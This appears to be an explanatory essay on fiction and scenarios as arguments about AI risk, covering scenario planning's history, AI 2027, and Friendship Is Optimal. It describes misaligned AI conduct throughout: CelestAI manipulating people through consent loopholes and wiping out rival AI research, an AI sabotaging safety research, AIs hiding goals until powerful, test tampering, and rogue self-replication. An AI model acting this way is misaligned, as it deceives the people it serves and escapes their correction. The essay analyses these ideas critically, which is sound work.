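# Fiction as a vehicle for arguments about AI risk

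## What AI scenarios are, and how they differ from forecasts and thought experiments

An AI scenario is a connected account of one way the future of artificial intelligence could go, usually step by step and with dates. People who worry about advanced AI have put many of their best-known arguments into this form, or into related ones such as fables and fan fiction. For example, *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues, follows an invented company as it builds ever more capable AI systems. The systems kill nearly everyone in one ending and turn out to be safe in the other. Most writing of this sort relies on the ideas of superintelligence, misaligned AI and the AI race.

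Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was good only at chess. It also excludes the scientific community, because in many fields, such as conversation, the community does worse than a single person. A program that did better physics than any physicist and negotiated better than any diplomat would be a candidate. Such a program could also do AI research and help build its successor. Bostrom, a philosopher, thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days.

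A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Companies train a modern AI, which is a large neural network, on examples and rewards and then watch what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Suppose a company wants an honest assistant and rewards every answer that its testers judge honest. It may get an honest assistant, or one that is honest wherever the testers can check and invents things elsewhere. Both would earn the same marks during training. *AI 2027* stresses that a company can write down the principles it wants and train for them, but cannot yet look inside the finished network to confirm that the training worked.

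An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI first, which gives each a reason to cut precautions. Two companies might each want to spend three months testing a new model. If only one does, it falls three months behind, so both may skip the tests even though they think them worthwhile. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a similar choice. As Lifland retells it in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, a committee of officials and company staff sees signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, knows that China is only a few months behind, and has to vote on whether to slow down.

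### Where the word "scenario" came from

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, trace the word "scenario" to the Latin for a stage and to the Italian *commedia dell'arte*, where it meant the plot together with backstage instructions for props and scene changes. Hollywood later used it for a film script. Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation think tank on how a nuclear war might start and unfold, is usually credited with bringing the word into the study of the future. In the version that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the old film term for Kahn's hypothetical stories because he found "screenplay" undignified. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized making up a story or myth more than forecasting.

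At least one soldier used the word "scenario" for military events before Kahn did. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, a RAND lecture, recalled that in the summer of 1944, before RAND existed, he heard an American general ask for the "scenario" of a recent military event. DeWeerd knew the word only from radio and film scripts and thought the general was joking. The general was asking about the past, however, and as late as 1964 the official dictionary of US military terms had no entry for the word. Kahn's group probably still deserves credit for applying it to imagined futures and making it popular.

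No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so planners had no case histories to study. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) offered scenarios as artificial case histories. Writing out a sequence of events also forced analysts to settle details they could otherwise have skipped, and it showed them the branching points where a different decision would have changed what happened next. Some critics complained that these stories had lost touch with reality. Kahn replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", but he admitted that a scenario may do little or nothing for the possibilities it leaves out.

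The stories were still fiction. In *The Future of Scenarios* (2014), the historian Peter Galison calls them "State science fiction" and places them between a story outline and a role-playing war game. He reprints one in which a Soviet general assures Premier Khrushchev that pressing three hundred buttons will probably destroy America without harm to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev worries that the officer ordered to fire will pretend the telephone line is bad. Galison finds that this and later examples share an apocalyptic setting, very specific detail, and some feature of the present exaggerated into caricature.

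The method spread from RAND to the oil company Shell and, later, to a nuclear waste storage site in New Mexico. Congress would not let the site open without a plan to keep people from entering it by accident, and the Environmental Protection Agency set the period at 10,000 years. A team of futurists wrote ten stories about how someone might dig into the site. In one of them, a mining company in 2091 understands the warning markers but doesn't believe them, and digs for potash. The story could be useful even if nobody thought it likely, as long as it described a way into the site that the designers of the markers had overlooked.

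Later planners mostly kept Kahn's reservation about prediction. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 published definitions of "scenario" and listed the 26 most common terms in them. "Possible", "plausible" and "story" rank near the top, and "probable" is not on the list. (This is partly because they read mainly authors from the school of planning that developed at Shell, which values plausibility.) The definitions also describe scenarios as coming in sets of contrasting alternatives, which makes it harder to mistake any one of them for a prediction. *AI 2027* has two endings partly for this reason. Lifland told AXRP that the authors feared a single ending would make readers think they were more confident than they were.

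### What each kind of text commits its author to

Four kinds of text about future AI are easy to confuse. What separates them is how much the author has to defend.

| Kind of text | The author's commitment | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Nothing about the real world | Only its faults as a story |
| Thought experiment | Something is possible, or a principle fails in some case | A hidden contradiction in the case, or a reason why the principle survives it |
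| Scenario | These steps fit together and could follow from the present | A step that the earlier ones do not lead to |
| Forecast | This event has such a probability, or will come by such a date | A record of outcomes that does not match the stated odds |

DeWeerd wanted scenarios to have no unexplained leaps or inner contradictions, and to explain what caused anything that differs from the present. He also thought that a scenario could survive a weak element because the rest would make up for it, whereas a single mistake ruins the prediction of a single event. That is true of background detail, but not of an event on which later events depend. In *AI 2027*, China closes most of the gap by stealing an American company's model. Without the theft, the race is not close, and the committee has much less reason to fear a delay.

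A forecast, unlike a scenario, has to be testable. The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, also publishes forecasts, including *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of the events it tries to date is the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is odd, but people can check later whether such an AI exists. When a scenario gives a date or probability for an event, that part of it is a forecast, and readers can score it.

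The difference between scenarios and forecasts is harder to maintain once somebody wants advice. *Scenario Designs* (deLeon 1973), a RAND report on war games, argues that a scenario meant to guide policy assumes more predictive power than anyone can reasonably expect of it. DeLeon's example was a simulation of the spread of nuclear weapons. Scholars cited it to illustrate the trouble ahead, although several countries in it got the bomb simultaneously, which had not happened in reality. Kahn's defence that nobody uses a scenario to predict works for a planner who is exploring possibilities, but much less well for an author who wants governments to act because of what happens in the story.

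### Four works as test cases

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would make their lives easier. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others answer that finding one will be hard enough, and fly off to look for an owl egg or an abandoned chick. A few stay behind to work on taming, with no owl to practise on, and Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends. The fable is a thought experiment about the rule that one should get a powerful helper first and work out how to control it later. It needs only one case in which following that rule looks reckless. It gives no dates or probabilities, and it doesn't describe steps leading from today's AI to any outcome. The objection that an AI is not much like an owl is relevant because it disputes whether the case carries over to AI.

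The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, and Bostrom's 2003 paper uses it twice, for different purposes. It first appears in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from ours, where Bostrom says that a superintelligence could have this one arbitrary goal and resist any attempt to change it. (A mind judges a change of goal by the goals it has now, so the change looks like a loss.) This is a pure thought experiment that challenges the assumption that anything very intelligent would want sensible things. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) later generalized the point into the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

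The paperclip example returns a few pages later, now with a cause and a consequence. Well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. This is the beginning of a scenario, though most of the steps are missing. A common objection, that no one would build such a machine, has some force against the scenario, which requires a real team to make a real mistake, but none against the earlier thought experiment, which requires only that the machine be possible. Popular accounts don't distinguish the two. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein’s paperclips* calls the case a doomsday scenario in one sentence and a thought experiment in the next.

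*AI 2027* combines fiction, scenario and forecast. Its authors call it a scenario and "our best guess". The invented company names are fiction, the chain of events that leads to the vote is a scenario, and the side panel and appendices contain numerical forecasts. The authors consider the narrative up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. For 2027, they think progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they describe.

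Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the date and whether the AI is misaligned. For the details, they made specific choices that they accepted would probably be wrong. For instance, they gave their AI one specific set of goals, and he recalled putting the chance of that set at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A scenario built from the most likely event for each month would still be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. The most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing very strange happens, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over five years is 1 − 0.97^60, or about 84 percent.

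Many readers took the whole scenario for a dated forecast, and they had some reason to. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column that ran first in The New York Times, Kokotajlo says "we predict" that autonomous AI systems will be "better than humans at everything" by about the end of 2027. The column calls the work both a forecast and "rigorously researched science fiction". Ali Farhadi, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, judged it as a forecast and found no scientific evidence behind it. When the authors gave later dates some months afterwards, the press reported a postponement, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

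In January 2026, AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the scenario's authors had never been confident about 2027. It had been the most likely single year for Kokotajlo, which is different from his median, the date by which he gave the event an even chance. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put well over half of the probability after it. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before the scenario was published, and Lifland's, for AI that matches top human experts across the board, was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on the blog of co-author Scott Alexander, mentioned the slip to 2028 and said the story stayed in 2027 because that was still the likeliest year "and because it would be annoying to change". The information was therefore public, but the project concedes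 that it had not displayed its medians very prominently. A reader who knew only the title and the interviews would have missed them.

People mistook scenarios for forecasts long before AI. DeWeerd recounts that in 1940 an officer, Matthew Ridgway, wrote the opening of a war game in which Japan attacks the US fleet at Pearl Harbor by surprise. His colleagues rejected it as too improbable for an exercise, though Ridgway needed only a situation that could arise. Japan attacked the next year. The anecdote survives because the scenario came true, and we can't tell from it how many rejected scenarios did not.

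*AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's next large scenario, does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. In it the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though plausible enough to aim for. It is therefore a scenario with an added claim that people ought to bring these events about. It also claims that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the two governments' action. Planners have long made room for such texts, and Spaniol and Rowland mention a school, *la prospective*, that builds scenarios around preferred futures. Among the uses of scenarios that DeWeerd listed, the one he called dangerous was writing them to make a particular weapon or strategy look good. By calling its scenario a recommendation, AI Futures Project at least makes clear which strategy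 it favours.

### The main works

- 2003: Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophy paper with the paperclip maximizer in it.
- 2012: *Friendship Is Optimal*, a My Little Pony fan fiction about a superintelligence.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book of argument that opens with the sparrows.
- 2021: Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that predicts the course of AI up to 2026.
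- 2025: *AI 2027*, a dated scenario with two endings.
- 2026: *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that its authors recommend.

Someone who reads an AI scenario may come away more worried, better informed, or both. To what extent can a story give readers good reasons to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, rather than only making the danger easier to picture?

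## Friendship Is Optimal and the argument it makes

*Friendship Is Optimal* is a short novel about an AI that brings about the end of the human species by doing almost exactly what its maker asked. It is fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. The author, who writes as Iceman, wanted among other things to draw attention to AI safety, according to the novel's page on TV Tropes, a fan-run wiki about storytelling.

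In 2012 Iceman shared a draft on LessWrong, a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Readers there who already worried about AI helped him edit it. He submitted the story to FIMFiction, a site for My Little Pony fan fiction, on 13 November, and it was published in parts starting the next day. The combination of AI and My Little Pony surprised people who came across it. In *MLP*, the essayist Gwern, who had paid the cartoon little attention until then, remembers it as perhaps the most unexpected of the pony stories appearing in the online communities he followed.

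### The plot and its loopholes

The toy company Hasbro hires a studio called Hofvarpnir to make an official My Little Pony online game. Hanna, who runs the studio and is one of the world's leading AI experts, builds an AI to play Princess Celestia, the ruler in the show. She gives this AI, CelestAI, one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

CelestAI begins by running a game, then invents uploading, which moves a person's mind into the computer that runs the game and destroys the body. The person wakes up as a pony in a private region of the game world that CelestAI has designed around them, with companions made to suit them. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill, and one is a girl running away from an abusive mother. Lonely people follow, and eventually almost everyone does. Within a few decades the last human on Earth has died, and CelestAI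 starts turning the planet into computing hardware, then other planets, then other galaxies.

Hanna did put limits on her AI. CelestAI may not upload anyone without their consent or coerce anyone into consenting. CelestAI follows both rules to the letter throughout the story.

The consent rule requires only that a person say or write that they agree, even if they don't understand what they are agreeing to or aren't in a fit state to decide. Lars, a colleague of Hanna's, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at one of CelestAI's centres, apparently because the AI has put a lot of real alcohol into his blood. He then agrees to upload. Most courts would throw that agreement out, but it satisfies the definition in CelestAI's program.

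The rule against coercion has a similar gap. CelestAI may not force anybody, but she may arrange events so that a person comes to want what she wants. When Lars objects that this amounts to the same thing, she answers that it isn't coercion under the definition she was given. After uploading, he spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that she could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it. He asks why she didn't lead him to want the alteration, and then realizes that she has just done so.

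A stricter rule would have blocked the beer, but it is harder to see what rule would have blocked the miserable month, since Lars was sober by the end of it and knew what he was asking for. The same problem appears on a larger scale when people who do essential but unrewarding jobs leave for the game. Life outside gets worse, which gives those who stayed better reasons to go. Each of them may decide freely and with full information, but CelestAI has shaped the choice, and any definition of consent based only on the moment of signing would fail to account for that.

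Hanna also had to specify whose values count, so she programmed CelestAI with a definition of "human". Far from Earth, CelestAI finds aliens whom few people would call human but who fit the definition, and she takes them into the game. Other living things don't fit it, and she breaks them down for raw material. This flaw in the definition does far more damage than the loopholes about consent because it is in the goal itself and affects which beings she serves. The rules on consent and coercion only limit how she may treat those beings.

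Some notation shows why such a small omission does so much harm. Writers in Iceman's circle expected an advanced AI to have a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score, and to choose the action with the highest expected score. Suppose CelestAI's score is U = S, where S is the total satisfaction of everyone who counts as human, and let L be the welfare of all other life. Because L is not in the formula, an outcome with satisfaction S + 1 and no other life beats an outcome with satisfaction S and any amount of other life. CelestAI has no grudge against the aliens, but the matter in their planet could run more of the game, and using it would not lower her score.

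### Which premises the story supports

Taken as an argument about real AI, the plot needs four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI pursues its goal as written, even where it knows that its makers meant something else.
2. Makers who get the goal nearly right will still leave out something that matters.
3. The AI will find what they left out and will have a reason to exploit it.
4. By the time anyone notices, nobody can correct or stop it.

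If all four hold, a well-meaning expert could build an AI that wrecks most of what she cares about. The story is better evidence for some of the four than for others.

The story is most convincing when it argues that a nearly right goal leaves something out. Readers can check this without trusting Iceman about computers. "Get the person's consent" sounds like a decent rule, but once Lars has had his beer, anyone can see what is missing. The scene therefore works as a thought experiment, like Bostrom's sparrows. However, Iceman wrote both the rule and the loophole, so the scene doesn't show how often real designers would make such a mistake, or whether they would catch it in testing.

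The claim that the AI would exploit the gap follows fairly well from the others. Asking for consent slows CelestAI down, and a system that scores outcomes by satisfaction does better if it gets the same signatures faster. The plot adds her extraordinary success, as she talks almost everyone on Earth into giving up their body. TV Tropes names only one person who holds out to the end, the last man alive. The wiki lists her as an "invincible villain" and says that some unrealistic nanobots help at a few points, but that she succeeds mostly through her speed and knowledge of psychology. She persuades David, a lonely student, largely with a speech about whom attractive women date, and the plot doesn't establish whether the speech is true. It works on David because Iceman decided that it would. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real AI could talk real people into something comparable.

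The story simply assumes that the AI follows its goal as written. CelestAI understands human morality well and could presumably say what Hanna meant by "human", but this doesn't change her behavior because her goal refers to the definition, not to Hanna's intentions. Presenting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis through a cartoon princess makes it easy to picture but gives no independent reason to accept it.

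The plot is more interesting when it deals with whether people could stop such an AI. Before CelestAI, Hanna had built another AI, Loki, for a game called *The Fall of Asgard*. The studio shut Loki down after it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. CelestAI, however, makes Hasbro a lot of money and keeps her players happy. The story plausibly suggests that a slightly wrong AI could be harder to stop than an obviously hostile one, because its users would not want anyone to stop it. This suggestion doesn't depend on CelestAI having nanobots or winning every argument.

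### How well CelestAI fits today's AI

CelestAI is a program that pursues a goal somebody wrote down. The language models of 2025 and 2026 instead got whatever goals they have from training. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay from the same online community, criticizes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's earlier writing for relying heavily on an AI that has certain goals from the moment someone turns it on and pursues them ruthlessly, whereas modern systems have no explicit utility function.

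Iceman came to much the same view, and later retracted the story as a picture of the future. He argued that language models work nothing like CelestAI, because they pick up human values from text and lack the utility functions that Yudkowsky's theories had led people to expect. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, the archive of his remarks on LessWrong, he describes himself as a long-time donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He complains that MIRI spent a decade on decision theory, which seems irrelevant if AI comes from deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He also thought such networks seemed unlikely to improve themselves suddenly beyond human reach, or to behave well only until they were powerful enough to stop doing so.

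Several people disagreed with Iceman. One pointed out that MIRI had run a research programme on machine learning and had declared it a failure before turning pessimistic. Another said it was too early to draw conclusions from the absence of runaway self-improvement, which nobody should expect until AI systems can develop their own software without close help from a skilled programmer. That was a fair reply, and it has grown stronger since, because models are now much better programmers than they were then.

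The consent loophole is the most dated part of the story. Hanna had to program a definition of consent, and CelestAI could satisfy it with a drunk man's yes. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about consent and will readily explain why that yes doesn't count, so its makers can use the ordinary word without defining it. Older writers on AI risk usually answer that a superintelligence would understand human values but not care about them. Their critics reply that the timing matters, because if a model understands what people mean while it is still weak, its makers can use that understanding in training instead of having to write the goal in code before the machine knows what a human is.

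A commenter on the LessWrong essay *varieties of doom* is hopeful about the definition of "human" too. The commenter suggests that a superintelligence that forms its concepts roughly as people do would tend to recognize other minds it can talk to as something like near kin, though this guarantees nothing, since humans are not reliably nice to each other either. Still, such an AI would differ from one that applies a fixed definition, accepting some aliens as human and turning the rest into hardware.

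Only the part of the story's argument about rewards still holds. A model that learns to pass a coding test by tampering with the test has found a gap between what its makers rewarded and what they wanted. It may even be able to predict that they would object. CelestAI is still a useful comparison because she, too, can tell what her maker meant. But her fault is in a sentence that Hanna could have reread and corrected, and a trained network contains no such sentence.

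Iceman has also argued, at least half jokingly, that CelestAI is significantly more likely than the better-known paperclip maximizer, because more people would try to build her and the internet contains more discussion of ponies. He seems to have meant future language models to learn from the comment. Another user replied, also jokingly, that "through friendship and ponies" is an inaccurate summary of her objective, since humans exist in some of the official My Little Pony films and she would surely let people stay human. The jokes reflect a real change in the problem, because if an AI gets its idea of a goal from what people have written, no single author settles what that goal means. Its meaning depends on a large body of text whose writers disagree.

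He later adopted a standard of evidence that his own story, like all fiction, cannot meet. He wrote that computer security people expect a proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, before they take a danger seriously, and that anyone without one is probably giving a pet idea more attention than it deserves. Others on the forum thought this standard too strict. One observed that the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that a system is safe. Another observed that cryptographers were holding conferences on the threat from quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration available was factoring 15 into 3 and 5. But the cryptographers had a mathematical argument that larger machines would do worse damage, and they didn't need fiction to find it persuasive.

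### Hanna's rivals

There are hints that Hanna knows more or less what CelestAI will do and goes ahead because somebody will build a superintelligence anyway, and if she waits, it may be one that cares nothing for people. TV Tropes is not quite consistent about this, since the same entry says both that she doesn't realize what her creation will lead to and that she may have chosen it as the best outcome available.

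The rest of the plot supports her position. A depressed programmer accidentally makes an AI, which CelestAI destroys when it is about to release an artificial plague that would have pulled every human face into a kind of smile. When CelestAI discovers other researchers working on their own AIs, she breaks into every website she can find that hosts Hanna's research and deletes it. She also persuades as many programmers with the relevant knowledge as she can to upload, which removes them as competitors and satisfies their values.

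Some readers have accepted Hanna's comparison. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the science fiction series Eldraeverse, calls the story's humans "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" by the standards of people who tinker with making gods, especially given the other AI projects in the background. Most of the humans survive as minds recognizably descended from who they were. The writer would still have wanted much tighter rules on consent.

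This part of the plot is hard to reconcile with a warning about AI. If every rival is worse than CelestAI, then Hanna was right to hurry, and readers may conclude that careful people should build theirs first. Iceman could have included a more cautious team that needed another two years and would have got the definition of "human" right, in which case Hanna's haste would have been the disaster. That version would change the cast but not the facts about AI. CelestAI's victory also removes every rival and every copy of the research, so nobody is left who could build something to correct her. This is easy to overlook while she is saving everyone from the plague.

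### Horror or wish fulfilment

Many readers liked the idea of living in the game. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, the wiki's page for matters of opinion, notes that some people needed to be told that the story was cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. On LessWrong, one user replied to Iceman that CelestAI "would be a relatively good outcome as possibilities go". These remarks come from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how common it was to find the game appealing or horrifying.

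Iceman's way of telling the story partly explains the split. The reader follows David and Lars into the game, where they get perfect health, no ageing, close friends and as much sex or study as they like. David, now a unicorn called Light Sparks, compares the points he earned for an intellectual discovery with those for a good night in bed, and wonders whether the discovery really made him four times as happy. The extinct aliens are far away, and no one inside the game is likely ever to learn about them. Because readers see events mostly from inside the game, they have to make an effort to keep in mind what happens outside it.

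Readers also disagree about value, and no rewriting of the story would change that. Two readers can agree on everything that happens, including that Hanna's goal was slightly wrong and that CelestAI exploited the error, yet one may think a contented life among made-to-order friends is a kind of death while the other thinks it is better than cancer. The argument about AI also needs the premise that we should want to avoid this result, which the plot leaves readers to supply. Those who don't may come away wanting CelestAI. The destroyed planets are harder to welcome, although a reader can deplore their destruction and still prefer CelestAI to the plague.

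Some readers missed the story's point, though its message was not especially well hidden. A fan who reviewed a different pony story in *Mortal* (2013) grouped *Friendship Is Optimal* with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction as "stridently ideological with an upfront message". This reviewer hadn't much liked it but was grateful that it did not lecture about death, a favourite subject of the circle.

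Benman had a similar experience from the opposite direction with *Mortal*, a story about making ponies immortal. He gave Princess Celestia the case for accepting death and intended her arguments to fail on reflection. In the comments under the review, he reports that readers who already thought death acceptable found her compelling, and that he couldn't recall any of them complaining about how he had treated their arguments. He took this as a sign that he had represented them fairly. It also means that those readers could finish a story written against their view without changing their minds. In both cases, the author had much less control over readers' conclusions than over the plot.

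### Stories by other writers

Iceman allowed others to write in his setting, which fans call the Optimalverse, and set up a FIMFiction group for their stories. A document called *The Rules of the Optimalverse* covers details that the original left out. Later stories include *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* and *Let's Play: Equestria Online!*, and several have their own entries on TV Tropes. Some of the best known show the same events from a viewpoint that Iceman covered only briefly.

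*Caelum Est Conterrens*, by Chatoyance, follows Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game and must decide whether to leave her body for it. The title is Latin for roughly "heaven is terrifying". The story begins long before that decision, when an ordinary customer brings home a tablet for playing the game, and it includes pages from an invented user manual. One reader thought this filled a gap in the original, which had not shown how normal players become attached enough to consider emigrating. Early comments on the story express both delight and unease, sometimes in the same line. One person was "squeeing along with Síofra" and asked whether that was wrong. Another was unnerved that the game pronounced Síofra's unusual name correctly the first time, and someone else pointed out that players expect a good game to do that.

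A commenter who is evidently Iceman conceded a fault in his own book. Critics had said that CelestAI talks to every character in the same way, and he agreed that she would adapt to each of them. He didn't mind if Chatoyance gave CelestAI a different voice, as long as the character followed her programming "to its logical conclusion". The fault matters to the argument as well as the style, because the plot depends on CelestAI persuading almost anyone, and an AI that spoke to Lars the same way as to a frightened child would be much less likely to succeed.

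*Always Say No*, by Defoloce, takes place after most people have gone. According to TV Tropes, its hero is Greg, a former US Army soldier whom CelestAI recruits to reach people in the ruins who are now willing to upload. The story shows the long decline outside the game, a period the original covers quickly. Skyros's *Veritas Vos Liberabit* (2015) goes back to the beginning. Its main character, Ryan Szilard, suspects that Hofvarpnir is secretly working on a general AI, which makes him the kind of outside critic that Iceman's plot mostly lacks. He shares a surname with the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the American government about the atomic bomb.

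Readers expected these writers to match the original even in small details. One commenter thought *Caelum Est Conterrens* was a good story but objected that the tablet's controller should not run on batteries, and that Hasbro had said in Iceman's story that the device could cost no more than 50 dollars, plus a monthly subscription.

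## What scenario writing shares with fan fiction

The reader who complained about batteries in a game controller was defending the canon of *Friendship Is Optimal*, the facts about its world that readers accept as settled. Fans judge a new story partly by how well it sticks to the canon. Several critics have called AI scenarios fan fiction too, some as a remark about style and others as a reason not to believe the scenarios.

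In the introduction to their collection *Fan Fiction and Fan Communities in the Age of the Internet*, Busse and Hellekson (2006) describe fan fiction as a community's joint work. Writers borrow a world, change endings they dislike and build on each other's stories. They rely on volunteer editors, and they often post a story in parts and revise it after comments. Policy analysts and academics also do some of these things, so sharing one of them may not make an AI scenario much like fan fiction.

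### A borrowed world

The essay *The Promise and Potential of Fan Fiction* quotes a narrow definition by the scholar Francesca Coppa, under which fan fiction uses characters from works whose copyright someone else owns. *AI 2027* doesn't fit that definition, because the AI industry is not a copyrighted work, but it does borrow its cast. Its leading American company is called OpenBrain, which sounds a lot like OpenAI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discuss the scenario on their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2025, *AGI*), where Hanna interprets the name of the Chinese company, DeepCent, as a blend of DeepSeek and Tencent.

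Fan writers also change names when they want to sell a story. E. L. James turned her online *Twilight* novel into *Fifty Shades of Grey* by removing the names, the vampires and anything else that might infringe copyright. Fans call this "filing off the serial numbers". James needed a book that worked without *Twilight*, but scenario writers need readers to recognize the real industry behind OpenBrain, because otherwise readers have no reason to care what happens to the company.

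Kokotajlo and his coauthors explain that they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. This only partly worked. In *AGI probably not 2027*, a long critique from August 2025, the blogger SE Gyges reads OpenBrain as OpenAI throughout. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion called this a misreading but admitted that a casual reader could easily make it.

A scenario's closest equivalent to a canon is the public record up to the day it appears. That record keeps growing, like a television series that is still on the air. When a new episode contradicts a fan story, fans can treat the story as an alternate universe and still enjoy it, but a scenario's forecast is wrong if later events contradict it. For example, *AI 2027* forecast that AI agents would score 85 percent on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best result that June was about 75 percent.

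Fans also use the word "fanon" for details that the community made up and has repeated so often that they feel like part of the source, even where the source contradicts them. Something similar could happen with AI scenarios. Many stories feature an AI that hides its real goals until it is powerful, and a regular reader may come to think of this as established fact. How often the idea appears in stories is not evidence for or against it, though experiments on real models can support or weaken it.

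### Instalments, comments and editors

*Friendship Is Optimal* came out in parts, so readers could comment before they knew the ending. Busse and Hellekson think this is much of the appeal of an unfinished story. *AI 2027* came out all at once, in April 2025. Its writers drafted it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, and when they reached the end they threw the draft away and started again. But the public saw none of this and could not influence the plot.

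Fan writers often show a draft to a beta reader, a volunteer who checks the spelling, the style, and whether the characters still behave like themselves. Beta reading happened on a large scale at FIMFiction, where Iceman posted his story. Oxford Internet Institute's *‘You’ve got to share. You’ve got to care’* (2015) put the site at over a billion words by more than thirty thousand authors. Some beta readers there hoped to have their own fiction read in return, and others wanted to help beginners with grammar and basic plotting.

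*AI 2027* drew on outside help, as fan fiction often does. More than 100 people gave feedback, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the parts of governments and companies. Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text, and his coauthors credit him with the fun parts. But most think tanks also send their reports to outside readers. An expert on computer chips is supposed to check a draft against the real world, while a beta reader checks fan fiction against its source material.

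A FIMFiction editor told the Oxford Internet Institute that the pony fandom was known for being very encouraging, and that some people thought this enabled bad artistic habits. Scenario writing could have a similar problem, because reviewers who already accept a scenario's premises may correct its details well but not notice that a premise is wrong.

### New endings

An "episode fix" is a fan story that rewrites an event from the source so that it turns out as the fan would have liked. The happier ending of *AI 2027* has a similar origin. The writers say they were not aiming at any particular outcome when they wrote the first, deadly ending. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They found this harder because they had to get from a bad situation to a good result, and it took them several drafts.

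The podcast notes *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* present *AI 2040: Plan A* as a fix for both endings of *AI 2027*, since even the happier one leaves power irreversibly concentrated. In the new story, the two governments make a verified deal, and researchers get a decade to work on making AI safe.

A scenario can have two endings without resembling fan fiction. Kahn valued scenarios for their branching points half a century earlier. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also gives each scenario two endings. One of the five, in which AI runs into technical limits and stays narrow, would be dull as fan fiction.

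It matters more whether the writer chose the ending first. Someone working back from a good outcome will be tempted, at every uncertain step, to pick the event that helps. In the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, for instance, the company's researchers get a working lie detector in time to expose their AI. That could happen, and the branch is a fair demonstration that one can imagine a way out, but it is very little evidence about the odds. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* sensibly argues that exercises in hope are good as long as the writer flags them. AI Futures Project flagged *Plan A* by calling it a recommendation.

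### Readers' own branches

Scenario writing most resembles fan fiction when readers write their own versions of a published scenario. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* departs from the original story in mid-2026, when somebody releases a capable AI model for anyone to download and copies of it begin to run and multiply without human control. By November, about 100,000 copies are at large, and 70 percent of them are just trying to make money. The writer keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and the numbered Agent models, recommends reading the original first, and lists the main departures from it, much as fan writers use a header to tell readers what a story contains.

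Scenario writing most resembles fan fiction in its small details. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the fictional company OpenBrain has a net approval rating of −32 percent in April 2027, and the writer notes that it was −28 percent in *AI 2027*. The comparison makes sense only to someone who treats the *AI 2027* figure as canon.

Another reader's scenario, *AI 202X*, also has an OpenBrain, and it mentions the *Rogue Replication Timeline* as one way events might go. By then readers were building on each other's stories, as happened with the Optimalverse. Unlike most fan fiction, the *Rogue Replication Timeline* comes with its own forecasts, including one of how many rogue AIs there would be, so people can dispute the calculation as well as the plot.

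Kokotajlo's team had asked for alternative scenarios and planned to give away thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. Alexander, quoted in Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, hoped that the story would be concrete enough for people to call it totally wrong and "write their own thing". Lunt had been looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but realized that this wouldn't count without public predictions, and so published some. One of the scenario's authors, commenting under the SE Gyges critique, wished that more critics would write scenarios, because two scenarios are easier to compare than a scenario and a list of complaints.

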